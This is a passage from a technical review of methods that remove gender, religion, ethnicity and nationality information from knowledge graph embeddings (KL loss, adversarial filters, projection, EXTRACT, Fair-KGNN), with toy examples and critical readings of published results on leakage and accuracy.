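| 10 | 0.660 | 0.672 |
| 50 | 0.658 | 0.663 |
| 100 | 0.654 | 0.660 |

They chose a weight of 1 for gender and 100 for the other three attributes, the settings that removed the most sensitive information. Each weight needs a full training run, so tuning adds a lot of computation. They suggest that practitioners who care more about accuracy could use a lower weight and accept some leakage.

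The model with the chosen weights had an MRR of 0.679, higher than any debiased model in the table. The table appears to apply one weight to all four attributes. If it does, the model's MRR should have fallen between the results for weights of 1 and 100, so differences of about 0.01 in MRR may be partly due to chance.

### Attribute vectors and whitelists

A neutral vector makes legitimate predictions harder too. For example, a person's nationality helps to predict which languages they speak. Fisher and colleagues therefore learn an attribute vector for each value of a sensitive attribute, such as "female" or "American", and add it to the person's vector when the whitelist allows. For dot-product TransE the score becomes

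S = (h + v + r)·t,

where v is the attribute vector. The model learns these vectors at the same time as everything else, from the triples in which they appear. Someone with no recorded gender has no gender vector to add.

Suppose nun is at (−1, 1) in the toy graph, and the attribute vectors are (−0.6, 0) for female and (0.6, 0) for male. After debiasing, Ana and Ben are both at (0, 0.5).

| Person | Engineer (no attribute allowed) | Nurse (no attribute allowed) | Nun (gender allowed) |
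|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 |

The whitelist can bring gender back into rankings that are supposed to be neutral. Ana and Ben have the same score for engineer, but nun now ranks above engineer for Ana and below it for Ben. If Ana is an engineer, the correct answer drops one place because of her gender. In a trained model, most women would probably score low for nun for other reasons, so the effect may be small. Fisher and colleagues do not discuss this problem. Ranking the whitelisted occupations separately would avoid it.

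They labelled the relations by hand and whitelisted 60 for Freebase and 88 for Wikidata. Some examples:

| Attribute allowed | Freebase relation | Wikidata relation |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | An opera singer's voice type | Spouse |
| Religion | Religion that a person founded | Place of burial |
| Ethnicity | Languages spoken | Mother |
| Nationality | Place of birth | Member of political party |

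A prediction that someone is a nun may use gender and religion, while a prediction that someone is a doctor may use neither. Because all occupations share one relation, Fisher and colleagues also labelled the individual Freebase occupations by hand. They allowed gender for crown princess, religion for rabbi and nationality for samurai.

Wikidata has about 12,000 occupations, too many to label by hand, so rules determine which attributes each occupation may use. An occupation may use religion if its description contains "religious", "religion" or "divine", if it is a subclass of cleric, saint or religious character within five levels, or if its entry has a religion property. Similar rules cover the other attributes. There were fewer than five false matches, which were removed by hand. Occupations that the rules missed would be much harder to find, because someone would have to read the rest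 of the list.

Many of these labels are open to dispute. Allowing gender for "spouse" lets the model learn that most recorded marriages join a man and a woman, so it may rank a woman's wife below unrelated men. The whitelist makes such decisions visible and easy to edit, but each change requires retraining the model. Keidar and colleagues objected that this kind of method assumes someone already knows which relations need debiasing. Any attribute left off the sensitive list, such as age, also stays in the vectors.

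### Speed and accuracy

Fisher and colleagues compared their method with an untreated TransE model and, on FB15K, with the filters of Bose and Hamilton.

| Model | Seconds per epoch, FB15K | MRR, FB15K | MRR, FB3M | MRR, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated TransE | 68.4 | 0.680 | 0.684 | 0.493 |
| KL loss only | 71.0 | 0.671 | 0.682 | 0.485 |
| KL loss and attribute vectors | 89.4 | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.495 |
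| Bose and Hamilton's filters | 533.3 | 0.426 | not tested | not tested |

The KL loss added only 4% to the training time because it uses scores that the model can calculate along with its normal batches. Looking up which attribute vectors to add took longer and brought the increase to 31%. The filters made training almost eight times slower. For 50 epochs on FB15K, the full method took about 75 minutes and the filters took more than seven hours. These times come from an eight-core desktop processor, and a graphics card would probably speed up the filters' neural networks more than it would speed up simple additions. On Wikidata, the full method took about ten hours for ten epochs on a machine with 64 processors.

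Adding the attribute vectors raised the MRR of the typical whitelisted relation by about 25% on FB15K, 6% on FB3M and 12% on Wikidata, compared with using the KL loss alone. Fisher and colleagues don't compare these relations with the model without debiasing, so it isn't clear whether the vectors recovered everything the KL loss had removed. On FB15K, the right answer ranked first in 53.7% of cases with the full method and 55.5% without debiasing, a bigger drop than in MRR.

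### How much leakage remained

Fisher and colleagues measured leakage in two ways. The first was the score gap, which is the difference between the model's score for a person's true attribute and its scores for the alternatives. The second was the accuracy of a neural-network probe.

| Graph | Attribute | Score gap, untreated | Score gap, debiased | Most common answer | Probe accuracy, untreated | Probe accuracy, debiased |
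|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K | Gender | 2.79 | 0.19 | 0.767 | 0.990 | 0.767 |
| | Religion | 4.41 | 0.60 | 0.292 | 0.552 | 0.291 |
| | Ethnicity | 6.64 | 1.26 | 0.142 | 0.534 | 0.166 |
| | Nationality | 2.85 | 0.47 | 0.594 | 0.799 | 0.594 |
| FB3M | Gender | 2.25 | 0.01 | 0.778 | 0.990 | 0.788 |
| | Religion | 6.34 | 0.78 | 0.256 | 0.756 | 0.306 |
| | Ethnicity | 7.57 | 1.87 | 0.227 | 0.686 | 0.431 |
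| | Nationality | 6.41 | 1.46 | 0.380 | 0.844 | 0.435 |
| Wikidata | Gender | 2.06 | 0.49 | 0.777 | 0.998 | 0.979 |
| | Religion | 6.82 | 0.71 | 0.381 | 0.843 | 0.694 |
| | Ethnicity | 7.98 | 1.12 | 0.269 | 0.805 | 0.738 |
| | Nationality | 7.44 | 1.70 | 0.239 | 0.749 | 0.644 |

On FB15K the probe did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The same was nearly true on FB3M for every attribute except ethnicity, where the probe kept 44% of its original advantage over that baseline. On Wikidata the method largely failed. The probe still predicted gender with 97.9% accuracy, keeping 91% of its advantage. For the other attributes it kept 68% to 88%.

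#### Why Wikidata failed

Fisher and colleagues conclude that the weights were too low. They had tuned the weights on FB15K and reused them on Wikidata because another run would have taken too much compute.

Their FB3M results support this explanation for gender. With the FB15K weights, the probe predicted gender on FB3M with 97.9% accuracy. Raising the gender weight from 1 to 100 cut the probe's accuracy to 78.8%, one percentage point above the baseline. Neutrality to religion and nationality also improved when their weights rose from 100 to 500.

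With a higher weight, the score gap for ethnicity on FB3M fell from 2.72 to 1.87, but the probe's accuracy rose from 33.4% to 43.1%. (The table prints the new accuracy as "431", without the decimal point.) Fisher and colleagues do not explain the rise. A higher weight can therefore make an attribute harder to detect with the score function but easier to detect with the probe.

Kraft and Usbeck explain this differently, saying that related information in the vectors still reveals the attribute. This is compatible with low weights, since in the nurse example the occupation triple supplies the information and the weight determines how much of it remains. They also prefer FAN, the method of Arduini and colleagues, saying that it doesn't depend on attributes chosen in advance. But FAN's adversary learns from gender labels, so it also depends on such a choice.

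The FB15K results are less reassuring than they look because Fisher and colleagues chose the weights that brought the probe down to the baseline on that graph, then reported the same measurements as the result. When they first applied those weights to a new graph, the embeddings leaked gender almost completely. The method needs tuning on each new graph and testing on people left out of the tuning.

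#### What the score function can't detect

The KL loss only removes information that the score function can use. With dot-product TransE, the gap between a person's two gender scores is (h + g)·(m − f), where h, g, m and f are the embeddings of the person, the gender relation, "male" and "female". For a binary attribute, each update moves h along m − f and leaves the rest of the embedding unchanged. The "male" and "female" vectors can then learn a new direction that still separates men from women, and the loss can remove that too. But the gap always depends linearly on h, so even perfect training would only stop linear probes from recovering gender.

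Fisher and colleagues recognise this limit and checked for it with a neural probe. They say their results don't suggest a problem, but advise making the test at least as powerful as any system that will use the vectors.

The score gap is a poor substitute for a probe. For ethnicity, the gap after debiasing was 1.12 on Wikidata and 1.26 on FB15K, suggesting slightly less leakage on Wikidata. But the probe beat its baseline by 47 points on Wikidata and by only 2 on FB15K. Part of that difference may be because Wikidata includes far more people, and a probe with more examples can learn fainter patterns.

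### Does averaging filters leak attributes back?

Fisher and colleagues also tested Bose and Hamilton's averaged filters on FB15K, first with only the relevant filter and then with all four.

| Attribute | Score gap, untreated | Score gap, one filter | Score gap, four filters | Probe accuracy, one filter | Probe accuracy, four filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2.79 | 2.75 | 6.85 | 0.933 | 0.934 |
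| Religion | 4.41 | 3.15 | 9.76 | 0.406 | 0.423 |
| Ethnicity | 6.64 | 3.62 | 11.13 | 0.391 | 0.472 |
| Nationality | 2.85 | 1.53 | 5.46 | 0.732 | 0.736 |

Their explanation is that each filter learns to remove a single attribute, so the religion, ethnicity and nationality filters do not remove gender. In the toy graph, a perfect gender filter would move Ana's first coordinate from −0.6 to 0. If the other three filters left it at −0.6, the average would be −0.45, and her gender would still be obvious.

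Leakage of this kind can't fully explain why the four filters together produced score gaps about twice as large as those of the untreated model, because an average of −0.45 is still closer to 0 than the original −0.6. The filters likely also stretched the vectors, which increases every score without adding information. The probe adapts to the scale, and its accuracy rose clearly only for ethnicity. For gender, a single filter had already failed, so averaging had little to undo.

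Bose and Hamilton had reported the opposite. On MovieLens and FB15K-237, though not on Reddit, their combined filters hid attributes better than separate adversaries did. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement.

The most important difference is probably how the filters were trained. Bose and Hamilton train on averages of random sets of filters, which discourages one filter from letting another's attribute through. Fisher and colleagues' explanation fits filters trained one at a time. They used the original code but don't say whether they turned on the random sets. The sample command for FB15K-237 in Bose's public code for the method, *Flexible Fairness Constraints*, turns them on.

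That command also sets the adversary's weight to 1,000, while Fisher and colleagues used 10 to keep accuracy close to their own model's. A weight of 10 isn't unreasonable, since the sample command for MovieLens uses it, but they tuned their own method's weights for FB15K and don't report doing the same for the filters. The low weight also did not preserve accuracy, since the MRR was 0.426. Without an untreated model trained in the same code, it is hard to tell how much of the drop in accuracy came from the filters.

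The two papers also made different comparisons. Bose and Hamilton's "separate" adversaries each had their own embedding model, whereas Fisher and colleagues applied one filter or four to the same kind of model. Fisher and colleagues used TransE and real human attributes, while Bose and Hamilton's experiments on FB15K-237 used TransD and artificial attributes based on entity types.

*Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (2021), a study of recommender systems, gives a cleaner test of averaging. It compared averaged filters, trained with random sets of attributes, with a dedicated filter for every combination of attributes. The tests covered four recommenders on a film dataset and an insurance dataset, with three attributes in each. The dedicated filters leaked less information about the attributes in 17 of the 24 comparisons, but the differences were mostly small. With either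 method, a new classifier trained to predict the attributes had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.61, compared with 0.55 to 0.84 without filters.

Averaging can therefore work if the filters are trained together, but each filter then also removes some of the information that the others target. For example, a gender filter trained alongside an age filter also removes some information about age. In the study, a single filter of the averaged type gave worse recommendations than a dedicated one in most cases.

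### Occupation predictions after debiasing

Fisher and colleagues opened their paper with the example of women as nurses and men as bankers, but they did not measure occupation stereotypes after debiasing, either in the paper or in its appendices. They report whether the vectors reveal gender and how well the model predicts triples overall. Fully neutral vectors would ensure equal treatment in the non-whitelisted scores, but the Wikidata vectors were far from neutral, so the effect on predicted occupations is unknown.

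The one-step measure that Fisher and colleagues proposed in 2019 would not have settled the question, because with dot-product TransE it does not depend on the person's vector. A better test would compare the MRR of profession triples for men and women before and after debiasing, or the share of each group for whom the model ranks "banker" near the top.

The only later test of the KL method found for this report is in *Mitigating Relational Bias on Knowledge Graphs* (Chuang, Lai and colleagues, 2022), which used it as a baseline for a new method. They tested on three graphs: FB15K-237, one made from the Slovak social network Pokec, and one of basketball players, where they predicted salary and treated nationality as the sensitive attribute. The table shows the gaps in their predictions about people. Lower gaps are fairer.

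| Graph | Model | MRR | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 | TransE | 0.1605 | 0.0124 | 0.0181 |
| | KL method | 0.1352 | 0.0233 | 0.0261 |
| Pokec | TransE | 0.0717 | 0.0004 | 0.0012 |
| | KL method | 0.1220 | 0.0590 | 0.0067 |
| Basketball players | TransE | 0.2082 | 0.2571 | 0.2490 |
| | KL method | 0.2758 | 0.0857 | 0.1514 |

The gaps grew on FB15K-237 and Pokec and shrank for basketball players. Chuang and colleagues also compared occupations directly with genders. In that test on FB15K-237, the parity gap fell from 0.0209 to 0.0106, but the equal opportunity gap rose from 0.0153 to 0.0420.

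These results are only a weak warning. Chuang and colleagues don't explain how they implemented the KL method, and its MRR is 70% higher than TransE's on Pokec and 32% higher for basketball players. Removing information shouldn't improve predictions that much, so the two models probably differed in more than the KL loss, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of debiasing.

In more recent work, Das and colleagues measured bias in Wikidata embeddings in 2025 but did not try to remove it, and Sasaki tested fairness methods for graph neural networks. No later study appears to have repeated the Wikidata experiment with higher weights. Each run would take about ten hours on the hardware Fisher and colleagues used.

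## Removing a gender direction or a biased path

The KL loss and the adversarial filters both remove gender from people's vectors. Some researchers instead treat gender as a single direction in the vector space and remove the vectors' components along it. Others treat bias as a path in the graph that runs from a gender through a person to an occupation.

### Projecting occupations

Bourli and Evaggelia Pitoura published a projection method in 2020, and Bourli tested it in detail in a 2021 thesis. The method changes the occupations' vectors but not the people's, so the model can still predict a person's gender. It also works on embeddings that have already been trained.

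The gender direction is d = f − m, the vector for "female" minus the vector for "male". Researchers who study word embeddings estimate this direction from many pairs of words, such as "father" and "mother". Bourli argues that a knowledge graph needs only one pair, because every woman in it links to the same "female" entity and every man to the same "male" one. An occupation's bias score is the length of its projection on d, which is |o·d|/‖d‖. The debiased vector is

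o′ = o − λ (o·d / ‖d‖²) d,

where λ sets how much of the projection to remove, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The thesis writes the projection as the plain dot product o·d, but that is a number and can't be subtracted from a vector. Its results fit the formula given here.

In the toy graph, d is (−2, 0), so engineer, at (0.5, 1), scores 0.5 and nurse, at (−0.4, 1), scores 0.4. With λ = 0.5 they move to (0.25, 1) and (−0.2, 1), and with λ = 1 both move to (0, 1). In dot-product TransE, adding the profession relation (0, 0.3) puts Ana at (−0.6, 0.8) and Ben at (0.6, 0.8), so with λ = 1 both score 0.8 for either occupation, as they did after the KL loss. Ana's and Ben's vectors still reveal their genders. With this score function, a full projection also sets the one-step measure to zero for every occupation.

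#### What the scores picked out

Bourli used the same two graphs as in the amplification test. One is a part of Wikidata with 16.4 million triples and 2.4 million entities, and the other is FB13, an extract of Freebase with 13 relations and 75,043 entities. On FB13, Bourli compared Catholics with Jewish people, Americans with Britons, and African Americans with Germans.

The most gendered occupations in Wikidata differed between the two models. With TransE, bishop and antiquarian leaned furthest towards men, and softball player and netballer furthest towards women. With TransH, association football player and politician leaned furthest towards men, and actor and singer furthest towards women. Bourli compared these scores with the bias in the graph, measured as the gap θ between the shares of men and women who have an occupation. The correlation was about 0.86 for TransH and slightly negative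 for TransE.

Bourli blames TransE, which handles relations with many answers poorly. But the cause may instead be θ, which favours large occupations. TransE's list consists of smaller occupations dominated by one gender, which is a reasonable idea of a gendered occupation.

#### Results after projection

Removing half of the projection halved the average bias score, and removing all of it brought the score to zero. Both results follow from the formula, so they don't show that predictions became fairer. The effect on link prediction is more informative, and Bourli measured it for the 40 most gendered occupations in Wikidata (hits@10) and for the 20 most biased occupations under each FB13 attribute (hits@5).

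| Attribute | TransE, λ = 0 | TransE, λ = 0.5 | TransE, λ = 1 | TransH, λ = 0 | TransH, λ = 0.5 | TransH, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Religion | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Nationality | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Ethnicity | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The losses range from 1 to 8 points and can only affect triples that contain an occupation, since only occupation vectors change. TransH's average gender score fell little, perhaps because it was already 0.02 or less before the projection.

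To see whether predictions became fairer, Bourli listed the ten people the model ranked highest for each occupation and counted the occupations in which the favoured group's share of the list was at least as large as its share of the graph. The count fell with λ = 0.5 and further with λ = 0.8. However, an occupation also drops out of the count if the favoured group falls far below its share, so a lower count could mean either balanced or overcorrected lists.

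Overcorrection is a real possibility with the distance-based TransE that Bourli used. Projection puts every occupation at 0 on the gender line, but 0 need not be halfway between the men and the women. Suppose the women in the toy graph are at −0.6, like Ana, while the men are at 0.2. Their squared distances from nurse, where low is good, are:

| | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
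| Women | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Men | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Nurse now favours men by the same margin by which it previously favoured women. Engineer ends up at the same point, so men would now rank first for every occupation. The method assumes that the two groups lie symmetrically around the origin, but training does not guarantee this.

### Learning the direction from people

The separate "female" and "male" entities aren't available in every graph. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *EXTRACT*, instead find the direction from the people themselves, using their known attributes as labels. For a binary attribute such as gender, the procedure is:

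1. Train the embeddings without the attribute.
2. Find the hyperplane (a flat boundary) that best separates the women's vectors from the men's.
3. Take the vector b of length 1 at right angles to this boundary, and replace each person's vector u with u − (u·b)b.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the new vectors. Guo and colleagues did this for ten rounds.

The boundary is a linear classifier, so each round removes the direction that this classifier relied on.

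EXTRACT also includes a method that works during training. It adds a penalty to the usual loss for the distance between the average man and the average woman:

L = L_link + σ‖ū_m − ū_f‖,

where ū_m and ū_f are the two average vectors and σ is a weight. In the toy graph the averages are 1.2 apart, so the penalty starts at 1.2σ. Its pull on any one person is σ divided by the number of people in that person's group, which helps to explain why Guo and colleagues used weights as high as 150.

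For attributes with more than two values, one method shifts each group's vectors by a fixed amount so that all groups have the same average. Because the shift depends on the group, this method can't adjust the vectors of people whose attribute is missing. In Wikidata, that would exclude the roughly one-tenth of people with no recorded gender. A projection can adjust their vectors because it applies the same formula to everyone.

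#### Films and conferences

Guo and colleagues tested mainly on MovieLens, the film ratings that Bose and Hamilton also used, and did not use Wikidata or Freebase. The user vectors were learned only from ratings, but a linear classifier could still predict users' gender from them with 73% accuracy in a sample with equal numbers of men and women.

They also tested whether attributes behave like directions that can be added together. They averaged the users' vectors within each of 14 groups defined by gender and age, and tried to rebuild every average as one vector for the gender plus one for the age. The rebuilt vector identified the right group 79% of the time, against at most 14% when they shuffled the labels. When they added occupation, which made 241 groups, the figure was 23%, against at most 8% with shuffled labels. Gender therefore shifts the average user in much the same way at every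 age. This supports the idea of a gender direction for averages, but it is weak evidence about individuals, who can differ widely from their group's average.

| Treatment | Error of predicted ratings (RMSE) | Accuracy of gender classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Ten projections | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Penalty on averages, σ = 50 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Penalty on averages, σ = 100 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
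| Penalty on averages, σ = 150 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

Random vectors gave an error of 1.26, so the projections lost about an eighth of what the model had learned. The projections worked less well for age, where the classifier's accuracy fell only from 0.72 to 0.62 and the error rose to 1.01. Guo and colleagues list an error of 0.92 and a gender accuracy of 0.53 for the adversarial filters of Bose and Hamilton, both slightly better than the projections' results. Guo and colleagues claim that EXTRACT has the advantage of letting people see what it removes.

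The penalty removed less information than the other method and had a larger downside. If the averages had been equal, no linear classifier could have beaten guessing on the data used to equalise them, so the penalty must have either left a gap between the averages or failed to carry over to new users.

The result from *LEACE* also suggests why the projections took ten rounds. A linear map stops every linear classifier from telling two groups apart only if it removes the difference between their averages, and the direction that best separates the groups usually isn't the direction of that difference. Suppose the averages for men and women differ by the same amount on two coordinates, but the second coordinate is much noisier. A classifier will rely mostly on the first, so projecting away the direction it uses leaves most of the difference on the second for another round to remove. Projecting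 away the direction between the two averages would remove the whole difference in one round.

The other dataset, KG20C, describes 5,407 papers from 20 AI conferences. Guo and colleagues chose the conference as the attribute to hide, reasoning that a search engine might want to avoid an echo chamber of authors who cite one another. The shift reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying a paper's conference from 55% to 10%, below the 13% baseline, but it also reduced hits@10 for link prediction from 0.29 to 0.21. Because the hidden attribute is a conference, KG20C is a useful test of the technique but not evidence about social bias.

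### What equal averages leave in place

The strongest evidence against relying on one direction comes from research on word embeddings. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined the method that Bourli's projection is based on. That earlier method removes the "he minus she" component from the vector of every word that isn't gendered by definition.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words, judged by their original vectors, and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the words' original gender lean with 99.9% accuracy before debiasing and 92.5% after. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 of the most biased words predicted the gender lean of 4,000 others with 98.3% accuracy before debiasing and 88.9% after.

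Removing one direction barely changes most distances between words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Among professions, the correlation between a word's original bias and the number of male-leaning words around it fell only from 0.75 to 0.61. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction can measure a word's association with gender but doesn't determine it.

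Their test used the most extreme words, which also differ in topic. "Petite" and "breastfeeding" would probably be far from "training camp" and "journeyman" in any good embedding, so some of the clustering may reflect ordinary meaning. But a system that learns from the vectors can use the topics as a substitute for gender, which is the harm they were concerned about. Their example is a résumé-screening program that learns from such clues to favour men.

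Later work on text had mixed results. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the clustering test on vectors that depend on a word's context. Most debiasing methods, including the paper's own, failed to remove the association with professions. Hiding stereotypical first names helped slightly more than hiding gendered words, which suggests that names carry much of the information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduced the accuracy of gender prediction from GloVe word vectors to nearly chance, but had to remove more than one direction.

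Bourli's clustering experiment is the closest equivalent for knowledge graphs. Bourli sorted FB13's occupations into six clusters and compared the numbers of people from each group in a cluster's occupations with the numbers in the whole dataset. Projection made the clusters fairer, but many were still unfair. Bourli suggested that they might need stronger debiasing, a different method or another way of measuring distance. The experiment used λ = 0.8, which leaves a fifth of the projection in place, so it doesn't show what a full projection would do. Judging by the results for words, a full projection would leave unfair clusters too.

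A direction can also miss gender entirely if it works differently in different fields. Suppose a graph has equal numbers of musicians and athletes, and half of each are women. On one coordinate, female musicians are at 0.5 and male musicians at −0.5, perhaps because more of the women sing and more of the men play instruments. Among athletes the positions are reversed:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
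| Musicians | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Athletes | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 |

The two averages are equal, so EXTRACT's penalty is zero and no flat boundary separates the genders. EXTRACT would therefore leave the vectors unchanged. Yet if singer has the value 0.5 on this coordinate, the model scores every female musician 0.5 points higher than a male musician with an otherwise identical vector. He and colleagues found similar leakage within groups in image vectors, and their remedy, equalising the averages field by field, would work here.

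### Bias as a path through the graph

Graph neural networks build an entity's vector from those of its neighbours, so gender can reach an occupation without any special direction. In R-GCN, a standard network of this kind for knowledge graphs, each layer updates the vector of an entity v as follows:

hᵥ′ = W₀hᵥ + Σ W_r hᵤ / |N(v)|.

The sum runs over the neighbours u of v. W_r is a learned matrix for the relation r joining u and v, W₀ is a matrix for the entity's own vector, and |N(v)| is the number of neighbours. The general formula also applies a nonlinear function to the result, but the experiments below left it out for R-GCN. CompGCN combines each neighbour's vector with a vector for the relation before adding it, so it doesn't need a separate matrix for every relation.

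After one layer, the vector for "engineer" contains information about Ben. After a second layer, it also contains information about Ben's neighbours, including "male". If five of the eight engineers are men and three are women, "male" reaches "engineer" by five paths and "female" by three.

Chuang and colleagues call this multi-hop relational bias. They argue that neutral vectors for people wouldn't be enough, because the association between the occupation and the gender would remain. Their method, Fair-KGNN, appeared in a 2022 preprint, and Chuang, Lai and colleagues (2025) describe the same method in the journal version, *Fair-RGNN*.

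The argument holds when an application compares occupations directly with genders, or when a network's later layers add gender information from neighbouring nodes back into a person's vector. But if the person's final vector is neutral, predictions about that person can't depend on gender, even if the occupation vectors encode it.

#### The added objective

Fair-KGNN multiplies the vectors along a path, coordinate by coordinate. For an occupation o, the profession relation q, the gender relation g and a gender s, the product is

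Φ(o, s) = o ⊙ q ⊙ g ⊙ s,

where ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. Adding up the coordinates would give a DistMult score for a path with two relations. The objective has two parts:

- A, the length of Φ(o, m) − Φ(o, f), which is large when the occupation leads more strongly to one gender. The training lowers A.
- B, the distance between the vectors for "male" and "female". The training raises B, because the simplest way to lower A would be to make the two genders identical.

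The extra loss is S(A)/S(B), where S maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The full loss is the usual link prediction loss plus μ times this ratio. Of the four values of μ tested, 0.7 worked best. At μ = 1 the fairness scores got worse, which Chuang and colleagues attribute to the B term pushing the genders so far apart that the A term can't equalize the paths.

Since Φ(o, m) − Φ(o, f) equals o ⊙ q ⊙ g ⊙ (m − f), A is zero only if o ⊙ q ⊙ g is zero in every coordinate where m and f differ. This is stricter than Bourli's condition, in which a male-leaning coordinate can cancel out a female-leaning one.

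Chuang and colleagues illustrate the effect on three occupations with a different measure, the "inclination score", which is the difference between the lengths of Φ(o, m) and Φ(o, f). This score can miss bias. If both relation vectors in the toy graph are (1, 1), the products for engineer are (0.5, 0.2) for male and (−0.5, 0.2) for female. Their lengths are equal, so the inclination score is 0, but A is 1. Training on A avoids this problem.

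#### Results on gender and salary

Chuang and colleagues used the same three graphs as in their test of the KL method. They used gender and occupation on FB15K-237 and Pokec, and nationality and salary for basketball players from the 2016–17 NBA season, with salaries divided into six bands. The table gives the gaps in predictions about people for three-layer networks, averaged over five runs.

| Graph | Network | MRR, untreated | MRR, Fair-KGNN | Parity gap, untreated | Parity gap, Fair-KGNN | Opportunity gap, untreated | Opportunity gap, Fair-KGNN |
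|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 | R-GCN | 0.1701 | 0.1711 | 0.1406 | 0.0497 | 0.2492 | 0.1364 |
| | CompGCN | 0.2221 | 0.2238 | 0.0513 | 0.0361 | 0.0633 | 0.0312 |
| Pokec | R-GCN | 0.0635 | 0.0665 | 0.0059 | 0.0028 | 0.0102 | 0.0014 |
| | CompGCN | 0.2174 | 0.2112 | 0.0241 | 0.0023 | 0.0027 | 0.0003 |
| NBA players | R-GCN | 0.2471 | 0.2441 | 0.1571 | 0.0334 | 0.4043 | 0.1217 |
| | CompGCN | 0.3489 | 0.3460 | 0.2500 | 0.1255 | 0.2583 | 0.2291 |

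Every gap shrank, and MRR changed by less than 0.007. Results on the direct test of occupations against genders on FB15K-237 also improved, with CompGCN's parity gap falling from 0.0341 to 0.0003. However, a second table in the preprint gives the untreated CompGCN's parity gap on FB15K-237 as 0.0013 instead of 0.0513. If that figure is correct, Fair-KGNN made the gap much worse. With two layers instead of three, CompGCN's opportunity gap for NBA players rose from 0.1388 to 0.1574. The Pokec graph has 93,245 entities but only 44,808 training triples, so some entities never appear in training and its results mean little.

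The two parts of the objective conflict. For the three-layer R-GCN on FB15K-237, the first part alone cut the parity gap from 0.1406 to 0.0178 but lowered MRR to 0.1642. Adding the second part raised MRR to 0.1711 but also raised the gap to 0.0497.

Chuang and colleagues present R-GCN's large gaps as evidence that message passing amplifies bias. R-GCN predicted links better but less fairly with two or three layers than with one, and its gaps were larger than those of DistMult, whose score function it uses. Some of the bias may therefore come from the choice of network. On FB15K-237, PairRE, an untreated embedding model that learns two vectors for each relation, had a higher MRR than R-GCN with Fair-KGNN (0.1864) and smaller gaps (0.0151 and 0.0061). Switching from R-GCN to PairRE would have achieved more than debiasing R-GCN, although CompGCN with Fair-KGNN was still the most accurate.

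#### A shortcut that leaves the bias alone

Fair-KGNN assumes that bias follows a known path and that the product Φ measures how strong that bias is. But Φ includes the gender relation's vector, so the model can reduce Φ by shrinking that vector, without changing the embedding of any person or occupation.

In the toy graph with DistMult scores and relation vectors of (1, 1), Ana scores 0.2 for engineer and Ben scores 0.8. Suppose training changes the gender relation to (0.1, 1). A falls from 1 to 0.1 and the distance between "male" and "female" stays the same, so the added loss improves. The model still gets both genders right, because Ana now scores 0.16 for female and 0.04 for male, so the usual loss penalizes the change only mildly. But the scores for engineer don't involve the gender relation, so they stay at 0.2 and 0.8.

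The gaps in predictions about people shrank, which suggests that the real networks did more than use this shortcut. They may still have used it in part, and comparing the relation vectors before and after training would show whether they did.

The path also has to start at an entity that the researcher has listed as sensitive. If the graph links Ana to a women's football team, the team's vector affects hers and then her occupation's, just as the vector for "female" does, but the added loss doesn't cover that path. Sasaki's 2025 benchmark of fairness methods for graph neural networks doesn't show how much this matters, because it left out Fair-KGNN and turned each knowledge graph into a network of people with unlabelled links, in which no path leads from a gender to an occupation.

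## What neutrality costs in accuracy

Papers on debiasing usually report that predictions stay accurate. Fisher and colleagues' full method (2020) lowered the MRR on FB15K by only 0.001, but Bose and Hamilton's three filters (2019) raised the error of predicted film ratings by 17%. Both teams measured accuracy on facts held back from the training data. These facts have the same skew as the training facts, so a model that ignores gender scores lower because it misses a real correlation.

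### A test with the same skew

Suppose a graph contains only the engineers and nurses from the 2019 Wikidata count, and a model has to rank the two occupations for each person. A model that uses only the person's gender ranks "engineer" first for men and "nurse" first for women. A neutral model with no other information ranks "engineer" first for everyone, because engineers are more common.

| Group | People | Reciprocal rank, gender only | Reciprocal rank, neutral |
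|---|---|---|---|
| Male engineers | 27,333 | 1 | 1 |
| Female engineers | 1,124 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Male nurses | 212 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Female nurses | 1,896 | 1 | 0.5 |
| MRR, all people | 30,565 | 0.978 | 0.966 |
| MRR, four groups weighted equally | | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The neutral model scores slightly worse because the test contains more female nurses than female engineers. The loss falls entirely on women, whose MRR drops from 0.81 to 0.69, even though scores improve for every female engineer. Weighting the four groups equally removes the loss. A real model would also use birthplaces, employers and awards, so it would depend less on gender than this one.

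### Losses that an average hides

Fisher and colleagues left the sensitive relations out of their test, so the reported MRR excludes the facts that their method makes hardest to predict. Averaging over the other relations can also hide a large loss on a rare one. In the Wikidata sample that Schwertmann and colleagues used in 2023, only 3,763 of about 155,000 test triples (2.4%) gave an occupation. If the MRR for occupations alone fell by 0.2, the overall MRR would fall by 0.005. If FB15K had a similar share of occupation triples, the loss of 0.001 there could hide a fall of 0.04 for occupations. Bourli measured occupations separately in 2021 and found losses of up to 8 points in hits@5 or hits@10.

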